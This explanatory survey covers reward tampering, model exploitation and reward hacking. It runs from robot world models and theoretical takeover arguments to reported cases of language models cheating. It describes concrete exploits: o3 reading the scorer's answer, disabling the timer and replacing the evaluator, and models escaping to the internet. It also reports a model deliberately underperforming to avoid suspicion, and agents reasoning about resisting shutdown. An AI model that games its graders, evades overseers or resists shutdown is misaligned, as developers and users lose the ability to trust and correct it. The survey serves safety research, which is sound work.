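Some agents practise inside their own world model, which is cheaper and safer than practising on a real robot. The model generates imagined experience, and the policy learns from the imagined rewards. If the model is wrong somewhere, the policy can learn to take advantage of the error. *RENEW* (2026) defines this problem, *model exploitation*, as finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to get high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in 2018, in early work on training agents inside learned world models.

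Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot's policy for lifting a box by its handle entirely in a world model built from recordings of the real robot. In one imagined episode, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box in with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

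Amigo and colleagues repaired the world model by running the cheating policies on the real robot and training the model on recordings of what happened. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts. A policy trained only in a smaller world model, which they describe as "confidently wrong", failed all ten of its attempts.

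*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Write J for the total reward that a policy can expect. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In the box example, π might be gripping the handle and π′ waving from a distance. The paper proves that, except in degenerate cases, if the set of possible policies is large enough, any model whose ranking of them differs from the real one will reverse the order of at least one pair. It also shows that any instance of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking in the real environment by choosing a suitable second reward function, but not every instance of reward hacking can be recast as model exploitation.

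The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the reversed pair or that the mistake will be serious. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task, swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests the differences were small because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Short horizons help because errors accumulate. If each imagined step has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all steps are right is 90% for five steps but only 36% for fifty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* likewise derives a safe horizon within which the agent avoids a relaxed form of the problem.

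Other methods try to keep bad imagined experience from dominating training. *WoVR* (2026) starts imagined episodes near the decisive moments of a task, so errors have less time to build up into false signals of success. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined episodes for signs of hallucination and penalises the worst parts.

Model exploitation resembles blinding because the agent acts on a picture of the world in which it has succeeded, although nobody has tampered with its sensors. Unlike in belief tampering, the agent does not change its world model, but exploits errors the model already has. Scoring plans with the agent's current world model removes the incentive for belief tampering, but it does not prevent model exploitation, because the current model contains those errors.

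Unlike blinding, model exploitation leaves the real camera working. When the humanoid reaches for the real box, its camera shows that the box hasn't moved, and those images can correct the model. A robot with a photograph over its lens would keep collecting images that support its mistake. Model exploitation is therefore easier to repair than blinding, provided that somebody tries the policy in the real world and trains on the results.

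### When one part of an agent outgrows the others

Stuart Armstrong has described another way that an agent designed to score the real world, rather than a reward signal, might come to tamper. The agent has separate modules that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their outcomes, evaluate those outcomes and make the final choice. The design may be sound as long as each module does its intended job. But if the module that makes the final choice becomes very good at getting high ratings from the evaluator, it might choose actions that inflate the evaluator's later ratings, or even rewire the evaluator.

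A critic objected that this requires an odd kind of training, in which the choosing module learns to raise future ratings even though its job is only to pick the best current option. Armstrong also suggested that other modules might seek resources for themselves, but the evaluator would still have to approve any such plan. The critic regarded a mismatch between modules as an ordinary engineering problem.

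The objection is a good answer to the idea that modules will develop goals of their own, but uneven improvement can cause trouble even if they don't. If the module that suggests plans improves faster than the one that predicts outcomes, it will search more widely and find more plans that look good only because the prediction is wrong. This happened with the humanoid and its teleporting box. Corrupting the evaluator would leave the agent's perception intact, whereas this failure gives the agent a false picture of what its plans will do.

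### REALab and decoupled approval

*REALab*, from DeepMind, is a simulated 3D world for testing whether a training method encourages tampering. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel it cannot touch. Kumar and colleagues instead store the feedback as the distance between two blocks inside the world. The agent reads this distance, but it can also push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

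In the main task, small apples are worth one point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth ten. An agent trained on the block readings went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. This tampering leaves the agent's perception intact because its view of the room doesn't depend on the blocks.

Uesato and colleagues designed *decoupled approval* to remove the incentive to tamper. A supervisor scores an action with its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent needs to maximise only the next score. The scored action, called the *query*, is one the agent draws from its policy separately from the action it carries out.

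A small example shows why the separation matters. Suppose the supervisor gives cleaning a score of 1 and pressing a certain button a score of −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that gets feedback on its own action receives 1 for cleaning and 9 for pressing, so it learns to press. Now let the agent choose its action and its query independently, each with even odds:

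| Query | Score if the agent cleans | Score if it presses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press | −1 | 9 | 4 |

The button raises both averages by 5, so cleaning stays 2 points ahead, as the supervisor intended. The proof for policy-gradient learning works the same way. Tampering adds an amount independent of the query, so its expected effect on the update is zero.

These are some of the results in the apple task:

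| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
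| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from them, and decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement came from approval and short-sighted optimisation. Agents trained with both but without decoupling tampered when they came close to a block, but didn't go looking for one.

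The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering when it was tested on an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are strong for one simulated task, but the supervisor was unusually good because it was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. The proof also requires tampering to shift the scores for all queries equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the query is about the button. If the agent is equally likely to press or clean, pressing then scores 4 on average and cleaning scores 1, so the agent learns to press. If it starts out pressing less than 20% of the time, cleaning still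 scores higher.

The assumption would probably fail for blinding too. A supervisor who looks through the robot's covered camera sees a clean floor, and so scores "rest" too high and "vacuum" too low. This corruption changes the ranking of the actions, which decoupling can't correct. REALab didn't test blinding, because the agent could corrupt the blocks but not its own view.

MONA, a later method by Farquhar and colleagues, also relies on approval, but they consider its assumptions weaker than those of decoupled approval. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it may still tamper if it can do so in a single action. The approval must not depend on how the agent's actions turn out. In an experiment with language models, the cheating returned when they based approval on simulated outcomes.

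Good approval is hard to supply. In the camera grid, exact approval reduced camera-blocking to 0% and raised intended behaviour to 99.9%. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a trained approximation, the best run again showed no blocking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent may have had too little training, since Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps.

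Another approach is to put the evidence for the reward out of the agent's reach. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), a separate program cryptographically signs a record of every command and network request as the agent works on a computer. A verifier with no network connection calculates the reward from that record and the final state of the task's services, ignoring the agent's own account of what it did. Before release, each grader must give full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats. The released tasks include 40 of these cheats in total.

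This is a practical defence for software tasks, where designers can force every action through a recorded channel. It would do less for the household robot, because a signature can show that nobody has altered an image since the camera took it but can't show whether the lens was covered.

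## Which kind of tampering leaves an agent able to plan and defend itself

An agent that has seized a high reward can still lose it, for instance if somebody notices and switches the agent off. If the agent still perceives the world, it can see such a threat coming and plan against it, whereas a blinded agent has only its memory and whatever it arranged beforehand.

### Agents that can lose their code

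In their delusion box argument, Ring and Orseau first assume that nothing can harm the agent. They drop this assumption in the second half of their paper by moving the agent's program into the inner environment, where other things can read and rewrite it, as if the household robot kept its software on a disk that its owner could wipe.

The comparison case is a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. It gains from exploring as long as exploring is safe, because an agent that understands its surroundings can avoid more dangers. But it may stop exploring too early. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its code for one step, it will never try that action again, so it will never find out whether the danger has passed.

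The argument about the reward maximiser uses a simplified world in which the agent's code can be only one of two programs. One is the original. The other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. The original sets the box to give a reward of 1, so at every step

original code ⇒ reward 1

simpleton ⇒ reward 0

The reward maximiser's score therefore always equals the survival agent's. Both also look equally far ahead, so they rank every plan the same way. Ring and Orseau conclude that the two are equivalent.

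The argument also assumes that the agent loses no information by faking the reward. For this to hold, the rest of its observation must have room for everything the inner environment sends out, including the true reward. The robot can then collect its fake reward and still see its owner walking towards the disk.

The result also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works. For an agent that is still learning, Ring and Orseau say only that the same behavior is reasonable to expect. Another assumption is that the only possible replacement program earns no reward. If the owner could install a different program that kept the box at 1, the original would have no reason to resist, because its formula counts future reward regardless of which program obtains it. The agent therefore protects its own code only when nothing else would keep the reward coming.

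The goal seeker has to replace its observations to fake success, but it may need the real ones to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect one of two results. It may first find or create a safe situation, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the goal without the box, unless that is more dangerous than using it.

The prediction seeker is in a worse position. In its version of the simplified world, the simpleton lets the true observations through, and the agent would predict those badly, so it also has a reason to keep its code. But it needs information to live longer, and every look at the world risks a wrong prediction, which loses it points. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma" and suspect the agent would find the box appealing anyway.

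A knowledge seeker must survive to keep learning, which makes it somewhat more timid than before. It doesn't become a survival agent, because it would learn nothing by sitting intact in a safe place.

### The case that a sighted tamperer is dangerous

A survival agent threatens people if they might end its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) traces this argument to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent able to take over the world could neutralise every intelligent threat, including people, and then give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Armstrong's modular AI has a similar incentive on a smaller scale, because a module that has rigged the evaluator has a reason to protect it so that the high ratings continue.

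Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach this conclusion for an agent that has to learn from its reward what its goal is. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced:

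- The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The *proximal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis that the number on the box determines the reward. The best plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. If the camera is used only to read the box, this tampering preserves the agent's perception, and the agent can use all its other observations to guard the paper.

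The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defends them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simpler words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
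2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis that would make it dismiss the proximal one without a test.
4. A test that separates the two hypotheses is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough different actions available can probably manage it. The achievement in question is securing its reward permanently.
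6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win. Here the game is control over resources and infrastructure.

Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean able to take over the world. Cohen's essay does not predict that merely human-level AI would threaten human survival, except by helping to build something more capable. People would switch off an agent that tampered without the power to resist them, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn reward over a long period.

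Cohen gives the same answer to the suggestion that an AI would do something easier, such as overwriting the memory cell that holds its reward. Setting the cell to its maximum today would not prevent a shutdown tomorrow, so the agent would have to do both. It would also keep going once it was fairly safe because, as Cohen told Hear This Idea, it has no built-in reason to save energy. If it were 99.9999% sure of a million years of full reward, it would still build a defence against comets to become 99.99999% sure. People need energy for things like growing food, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the result as a competition for natural resources that people would lose.

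### Where the assumptions could fail

The most disputed assumption is the first, that the agent would pursue reward at all. Turner argues that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by working out what earns reward in each game and then doing it, which Cohen considers deliberate reward maximisation.

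One critic compared the agent to a monk who understands that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. Another pointed out that someone who plays for a high score usually doesn't want to get one by cheating. Cohen answered that the motive makes no difference as long as the agent is maximising reward. But a player who refuses to cheat behaves differently from a reward maximiser once tampering becomes possible, and good results in ordinary games cannot show which of the two an agent is. The video game example therefore establishes that some agents must learn from reward, but not that they would accept a fake one.

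This objection doesn't rule out reward tampering. Quintin Pope, who shares Turner's view, remarked that an AI might seize control of the button that delivers its reward to stop anyone from training its values away. An agent with almost any goal could have that reason to defend itself if it perceives its situation accurately.

The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the household robot earns 0.6 a step for cleaning, and thinks it 90% likely that reward depends on the floor and 10% likely that it depends only on the picture reaching the reward function. It can test this for one step by covering the reward function's separate camera. If the picture is what counts, the test earns 1 and so does every later step. If the floor is what counts, the test earns nothing and the robot goes back to cleaning. Ignoring any risk of shutdown, the test is worth this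 much over 100 steps:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (99 × 0.6) ≈ 63.5

Cleaning throughout is worth 60, less than the test, so the robot should run the test. Over only ten steps, cleaning is worth 6 and the test 5.9, so the robot should clean instead. Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent, but expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods.

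An agent can also be too cautious to run the test. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that considers only its most probable world models, enough of them to cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best. For the robot, the worst case is 59.4 for testing and 60 for cleaning, so it cleans. When the agent expects that a mentor could do much better, it lets the mentor choose the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event that has not happened before, even if designers never specified that event. However, nobody could compute the agent's decisions exactly in a realistic environment.

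Cohen makes an exception to the third assumption for an agent that knows only chess, for which "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. An agent that does useful work in the real world must already understand cameras and computers, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Pressing a button to mark rewards from covered cameras as invalid wouldn't rule out that hypothesis, because the agent could conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

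Cohen has proposed addressing the fifth assumption by sealing the AI and its human operator in a room together, with tripwires that end the task if anything threatens the seal. There might then be good theoretical reasons to think the agent could not reach its reward process in time. Few developers would do this unless they had this danger in mind.

A commenter also objected that the six assumptions support tampering but not catastrophe. This seems right. Catastrophe also requires that the agent value tiny gains in security and that it can get them only by taking resources people need. Cohen gives reasons for both premises, but they are additional claims about the agent's objective and circumstances. Cohen's essay puts the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more, even with figures meant to be optimistic. Those figures include a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose developers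 take no special care happens to violate at least one assumption. The figures are one researcher's judgements, and the reliability of the total depends on them.

### Easily hacked rewards as a safety valve

The opposite view is that an AI able to tamper with its reward would do little else. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked in a tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function".

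*The Lebowski Theorem*, a post that tries to state the argument fairly, applies it to an AI that maximises smiles. The AI could convert the solar system into microscopic smiley faces, but it would be quicker and safer to make its cameras transmit pictures of smiles or to raise the smile counter directly. A common reply is that the AI would know these don't count as real smiles. Defenders of the theorem answer that an AI that understood its intended goal so well would be easy to make safe. The post responds that designers have many goals and safeguards to get right, and a single failure could be catastrophic.

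A commenter on the post made the more basic objection that the words "bother" and "harder" assume a lazy AI. Effort matters to a planner only if it lowers the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. An agent with such a function would pass up an easy hack that lasts a week for a difficult one that lasts a century, if it planned that far ahead.

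David Manheim, a researcher who has written on AI risk, concluded from the theorem that easy opportunities to tamper may provide some mild protection, because an AI that can get full reward by tampering has no need to become more intelligent. Safety research that removes these opportunities one by one could then let an AI grow much more capable before it finds one. On this view, moderate progress in safety might be more dangerous than very little.

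Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, gave two reasons for doubt. An AI that had hacked its reward would probably try to protect the hack from its operators, which could mean taking control of everything around it. If it didn't, its builders would shut it down and try another design. Manheim then narrowed the claim, arguing that superintelligence comes from training and that a system might get stuck on tampering before training has made it dangerous. Dai found this more plausible but expected developers to fix each hack as they found it, because they want AI that does useful work.

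Constant reward removes the training signal, which supports part of the narrower claim. Dai's reply still holds, because developers will prevent tampering that makes their product useless.

Some designers have suggested deliberately building in a command that overwrites an AI's reward and then switches the AI off. Suppose a robot can get a reward of at most 1 per step and would earn 60 from 100 steps of honest work. A single step of full reward followed by shutdown would attract the robot only if it planned one step ahead. If it planned 100 steps ahead, the command would need to offer more than 60 at once.

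Two newer proposals avoid the shutdown. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving an AI what it wants if that takes few resources, for as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously. The main candidate is a desire for reward without a desire for influence. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes shaping training so that an AI that learns to hack rewards ends up with a harmless and easily satisfied kind of reward-seeking. In the robot's case, an owner who guaranteed a reward of 1 per step for good behaviour would be offering a total of 100, which no form of tampering could beat.

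These proposals suit an agent that can be satisfied. They would be less useful for the agent Cohen describes, which would also consider how likely the owner is to keep providing reward.

### Would the agent also edit its fear of shutdown?

Dai's objection to Manheim assumed that a tampering AI would care about its future. Another commenter suggested that, instead of taking over the universe, the AI could change its own expectations to predict a 100% chance of survival. The commenter's reasoning was that an agent willing to falsify its reward might as well falsify its expectations too.

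Dai replied that a planner would judge the change by its current expectations, just as an agent that scores plans with its current world model has no reason to tamper with its beliefs. Suppose the household robot shares one camera with its reward function and covers the lens at once. It then faces a 2% risk per step and expects a total reward of about 43 over 100 steps. It could also rewrite its prediction of that risk to zero, after which it would expect 100. But when choosing whether to do so, it still predicts a 2% risk, so it values the plan at about 43 with or without the rewriting.

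The commenters then asked why the same reasoning doesn't protect the reward. They answered that a reward maximiser evaluates an action by how much reward it would receive if it took that action. Seizing the reward channel increases that amount, but raising its own estimate of the reward does not.

One exception raised in the discussion is a robot rewarded for seeing blue that doesn't recognise a certain running program as part of itself. It might notice that large numbers in the program go along with high reward, and change the program to return a large number every time. If the robot also uses this program to compare plans, every plan would then look equally good, and it would have no reason to defend anything. This failure would be harmless, but it depends on the robot misunderstanding what it is.

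Another proposal would produce this harmless state deliberately. Its author predicts that any capable system will come to prefer a simulation it controls to the slow and unreliable outside world. If the system also lost all sense of a next moment, it could no longer plan or protect itself. Operators would recognise this when it failed to respond to a series of inputs. The author admits that no known hardware works this way and that the realistic version is a system stuck in a loop of high reward, which has every reason to guard the loop. A system that can still plan could also defeat the check by choosing not to respond.

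### Acting before going blind

A blinded agent defends itself badly, but it can still see and prepare before it blinds itself. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker, which looks for a safe situation before using the delusion box, is early evidence of this.

Suppose the robot with the shared camera first spends 25 steps making the house safe. It might fix the pipes, add a spare charger and lock the door. It earns nothing during this time, but it can see and runs no risk. It then covers the lens, and its preparations have cut the risk of an accident from 2% to 0.2% per step. Over the remaining 75 steps it expects

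1 + 0.998 + 0.998² + … + 0.998⁷⁴ = (1 − 0.998⁷⁵) / 0.002 ≈ 70

That beats both the 60 from honest work and the 43 from covering the lens immediately. The ranking changes with how far ahead the robot plans:

| Steps planned ahead | Honest work | Blinding at once | Preparing for 25 steps, then blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 16.6 | 0 |
| 57 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| 100 | 60 | 43.4 | 69.7 |
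| 600 | 360 | 50.0 | 341.9 |

If the robot plans fewer than 57 steps ahead, it still blinds itself at once, even when it has the chance to prepare. From 57 to 66 steps, honest work is at least as good as either kind of tampering. From 67 steps, preparation is the best option. After about 530 steps it is again worse than honest work, though a robot that looked that far ahead would have time to prepare for more than 25 steps.

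Sharing a camera with the reward function therefore protects against blinding only over a limited range of horizons. The period before the tampering is also the most worrying, because the reward still looks normal while the agent makes itself hard to stop. If the agent locks out its owner during this period, it has done the harm before it goes blind.

The risk of shutdown can restore the advantage of honest work. If the owner might notice the preparations and switch the robot off before it earns anything, a 14% chance of this lowers the expected reward from tampering from 70 to 60. Shutdown can also deter a robot with two cameras, which could otherwise fake its reward for all 100 steps and still see. If this robot faces an unavoidable shutdown risk of about 1.1% per step, tampering is worth no more than cleaning. If it can prevent the shutdown, tampering is worth 100 again. Sight therefore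 helps the robot only if it can act on what it sees, and a threat of shutdown that deters a weak agent may give an agent strong enough to prevent it a reason to fight the owner.

### Leaving a sighted helper behind

An agent can also have something else keep watch. The robot could cover its own lens without risk if it first built a helper that saw everything and prevented every accident. Over 100 steps, this is better than honest work if building the helper takes fewer than 40 steps. The robot would be blind, but together with its helper it would be as well informed as a robot with two cameras.

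Cohen expects an advanced agent to create other agents that gain power and feed it whatever observations its reward function scores most highly. Cohen argues that even an agent that scores the future with its current reward function would have a reason to do this. The original agent would then be in something like a delusion box, with capable agents guarding it from outside.

Delegation also weakens the off switch. Designers might make an agent indifferent to its off switch, so that it plans as if nobody could ever press it. The agent would still have other reasons to make plans that can continue without it, such as the chance of somebody unplugging it. If it built a helper to keep working, the helper would go on securing the computer's reward channel even after people had turned the computer off. A commenter on Manheim's argument imagined an AI that creates a helper to maximise the current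 in one of its wires and then burns itself out. The helper retrieves the AI's circuit boards from the rubbish and uses all the resources it can get to power and protect them.

The robot would have to build a helper that does what the robot wants, which is the problem its own designers failed to solve. A helper that maximised a reward of its own might tamper with that reward instead and neglect the robot. This makes delegation less certain than Cohen suggests, but a helper that pursues the wrong goal could still be dangerous to anyone else in the house.

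Using other AI systems as guards may not help if they also maximise reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a very advanced agent could offer its overseers a program that would secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. When the interviewer asked about making one AI's goal the defeat of another, Cohen thought this would be unstable, because people would stop listening to whichever AI first lost their trust, leaving the other free to act. The offer of maximum reward works only on overseers that believe it and plan far ahead. An overseer that scores only the next step would gain nothing from a promise of later reward, and one that cared about the state of the house would have a reason to report the offer.

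## What language models do when they can alter their reward or their evidence

A language model reads and writes text. Its *context* is everything it can read at a given moment, including its instructions, its earlier output and the results of any tools it has used, such as a program that runs code. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a *grader* scores the attempt, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the network. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model that judges the answer.

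The grader usually works outside the model's context, and the model may never read the score, so tampering is more likely to leave the model's perception intact. If a model rewrites a test so that any program passes, the task, the broken program and the edit all stay in its context. Similarly, the household robot can still see after it covers the ceiling camera, because it steers by its own camera.

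However, a model that writes code also runs tests to find out whether the code works. If it rigs a test, the next result it reads from that test will be false. The model can discount the result while its context still includes the edit, but long tasks outgrow the context, and the model may then have to continue from a summary that says only that the test passed.

### Models that grade their own answers

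Some training methods ask a model to judge its own work. Africa and Ting, whose definition of wireheading came up earlier, worked out when such a model gains by inflating its grade. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and Africa and Ting assume that:

- one action, the manipulation, earns an expected reward of 1 in any situation;
- actions that do the task earn at most *r*_task, which is less than 1;
- the manipulation is always available.

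Suppose the agent counts each later step at γ times the one before. Manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing the task once and then acting as profitably as possible is worth at most *r*_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − *r*_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*_task

If honest work earns at most 0.2 and γ is 0.9, manipulating immediately is worth 10, and manipulating after one honest step is worth at most 9.2. Later rewards don't affect the comparison because the agent can always manipulate at the next step, whatever it does now. The assumptions therefore exclude the accidents and shutdowns that made tampering risky for the robot. That is reasonable for a model that grades one answer at a time, but the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to manipulate during training.

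To see whether it does, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds at a time. There were three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An outside measure also scored the answers. For summaries this was ROUGE, which counts the overlap with a reference summary. The researchers compared three reward arrangements:

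| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | Reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Grade inflation is the average grade a model gives itself minus the average outside score. When Llama's own grade was its reward, its reward for summaries rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy was about 0.05. When the reward came from outside grading, both were about 0.20. Inflation was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right, so a model can inflate its grades while still doing the task.

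The Honest arrangement measures inflation when inflating the grade doesn't raise the reward. Part of that 0.55 inflation may come from the scale, since ROUGE scores are low even for decent summaries. If the Honest models summarised about as well as the Control ones, their average grade was about 0.75, and making the grade the reward raised it to about 0.97. The rest of the extra inflation would come from worse summaries, since summary quality no longer affected the reward.

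The experiment doesn't show whether the models still knew their summaries were poor. Each model had both the article and the summary in its context, so it might have given a grade it could tell was false, or it might have learned to write the top grade without comparing the two texts. Asking the trained model to judge the same summaries in a different format, with no reward attached, would help settle this. Examining its internal activity might also help.

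*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a model that changed the evidence used to set its reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, to answer questions mostly about itself and then give each answer a reward from 0 to 9. The rating reply earned reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly favour high ratings, but it did favour answers that led to them. The 60 training runs went in very different directions. One result was an answer that contained its own praise, "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10", which the model then read when it graded the answer.

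This is closer to blinding, because the model puts misleading text into the material it judges from. The blinding is only partial, since the question is still there and the praise is easy to recognise. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and the untrained model already gave itself high ratings. In one check, 42 of the 71 ratings that named a single number were nines.

### Altering tests and scoring code

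In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and in rare cases the models then rewrote their own reward code. A year later, evaluators found similar behaviour in commercial models during ordinary testing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks and reported what it saw in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output came out true. In a third, it replaced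 the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success.

Copying the answer is cheating without tampering, because it leaves the scoring process intact. Stopping the timer early is input tampering, because the scorer then works from a false time. Replacing the evaluator is reward function tampering. In every case o3 could still read the task and its own code, and it often described the trick in its output.

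How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench was easier to cheat because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder.

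METR also looked for signs that o3 knew it was acting against the user's intention. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions did match. Answers given afterwards can't show what o3 had considered earlier, but its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, contained similar plans in the cases METR checked.

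Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. The figures from METR's test, which Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints, are for one task with 20 attempts per instruction:

| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the task's author had in mind | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
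| Researchers will use the result in work on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few attempts, a ten-point difference is only two runs. The table is therefore no evidence that one wording is worse than another, but it is good evidence that o3's cheating on this task did not come from a failure to mention the rules.

More recent models do the same on harder tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete half the time. It got three estimates and trusted none of them: 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure,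 more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, when it left those attempts out.

Rogero, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, collects other cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one METR benchmark. The software company Cursor judged in an audit that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known answer for 63% of its successful solutions on a coding benchmark. Much of this cheating involved stealing answers without tampering with the score. Three comparisons gave conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more.

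The most serious case in Rogero's account involved OpenAI models in training. For over two months, the models exploited an internal software system, first using it to pass messages and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the faults and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Agents need good information about the systems around them to coordinate an attack like that.

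A model may give a reason for an exploit in its chain of thought without recognising that it is cheating. One benchmark study cited by Rogero found an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, but its author thought the models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct labels for a task without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, the model needed to know the right answers and what a person looking at the score would think.

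According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's November 2025 study, models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A better remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to break rules as it learns to hack.

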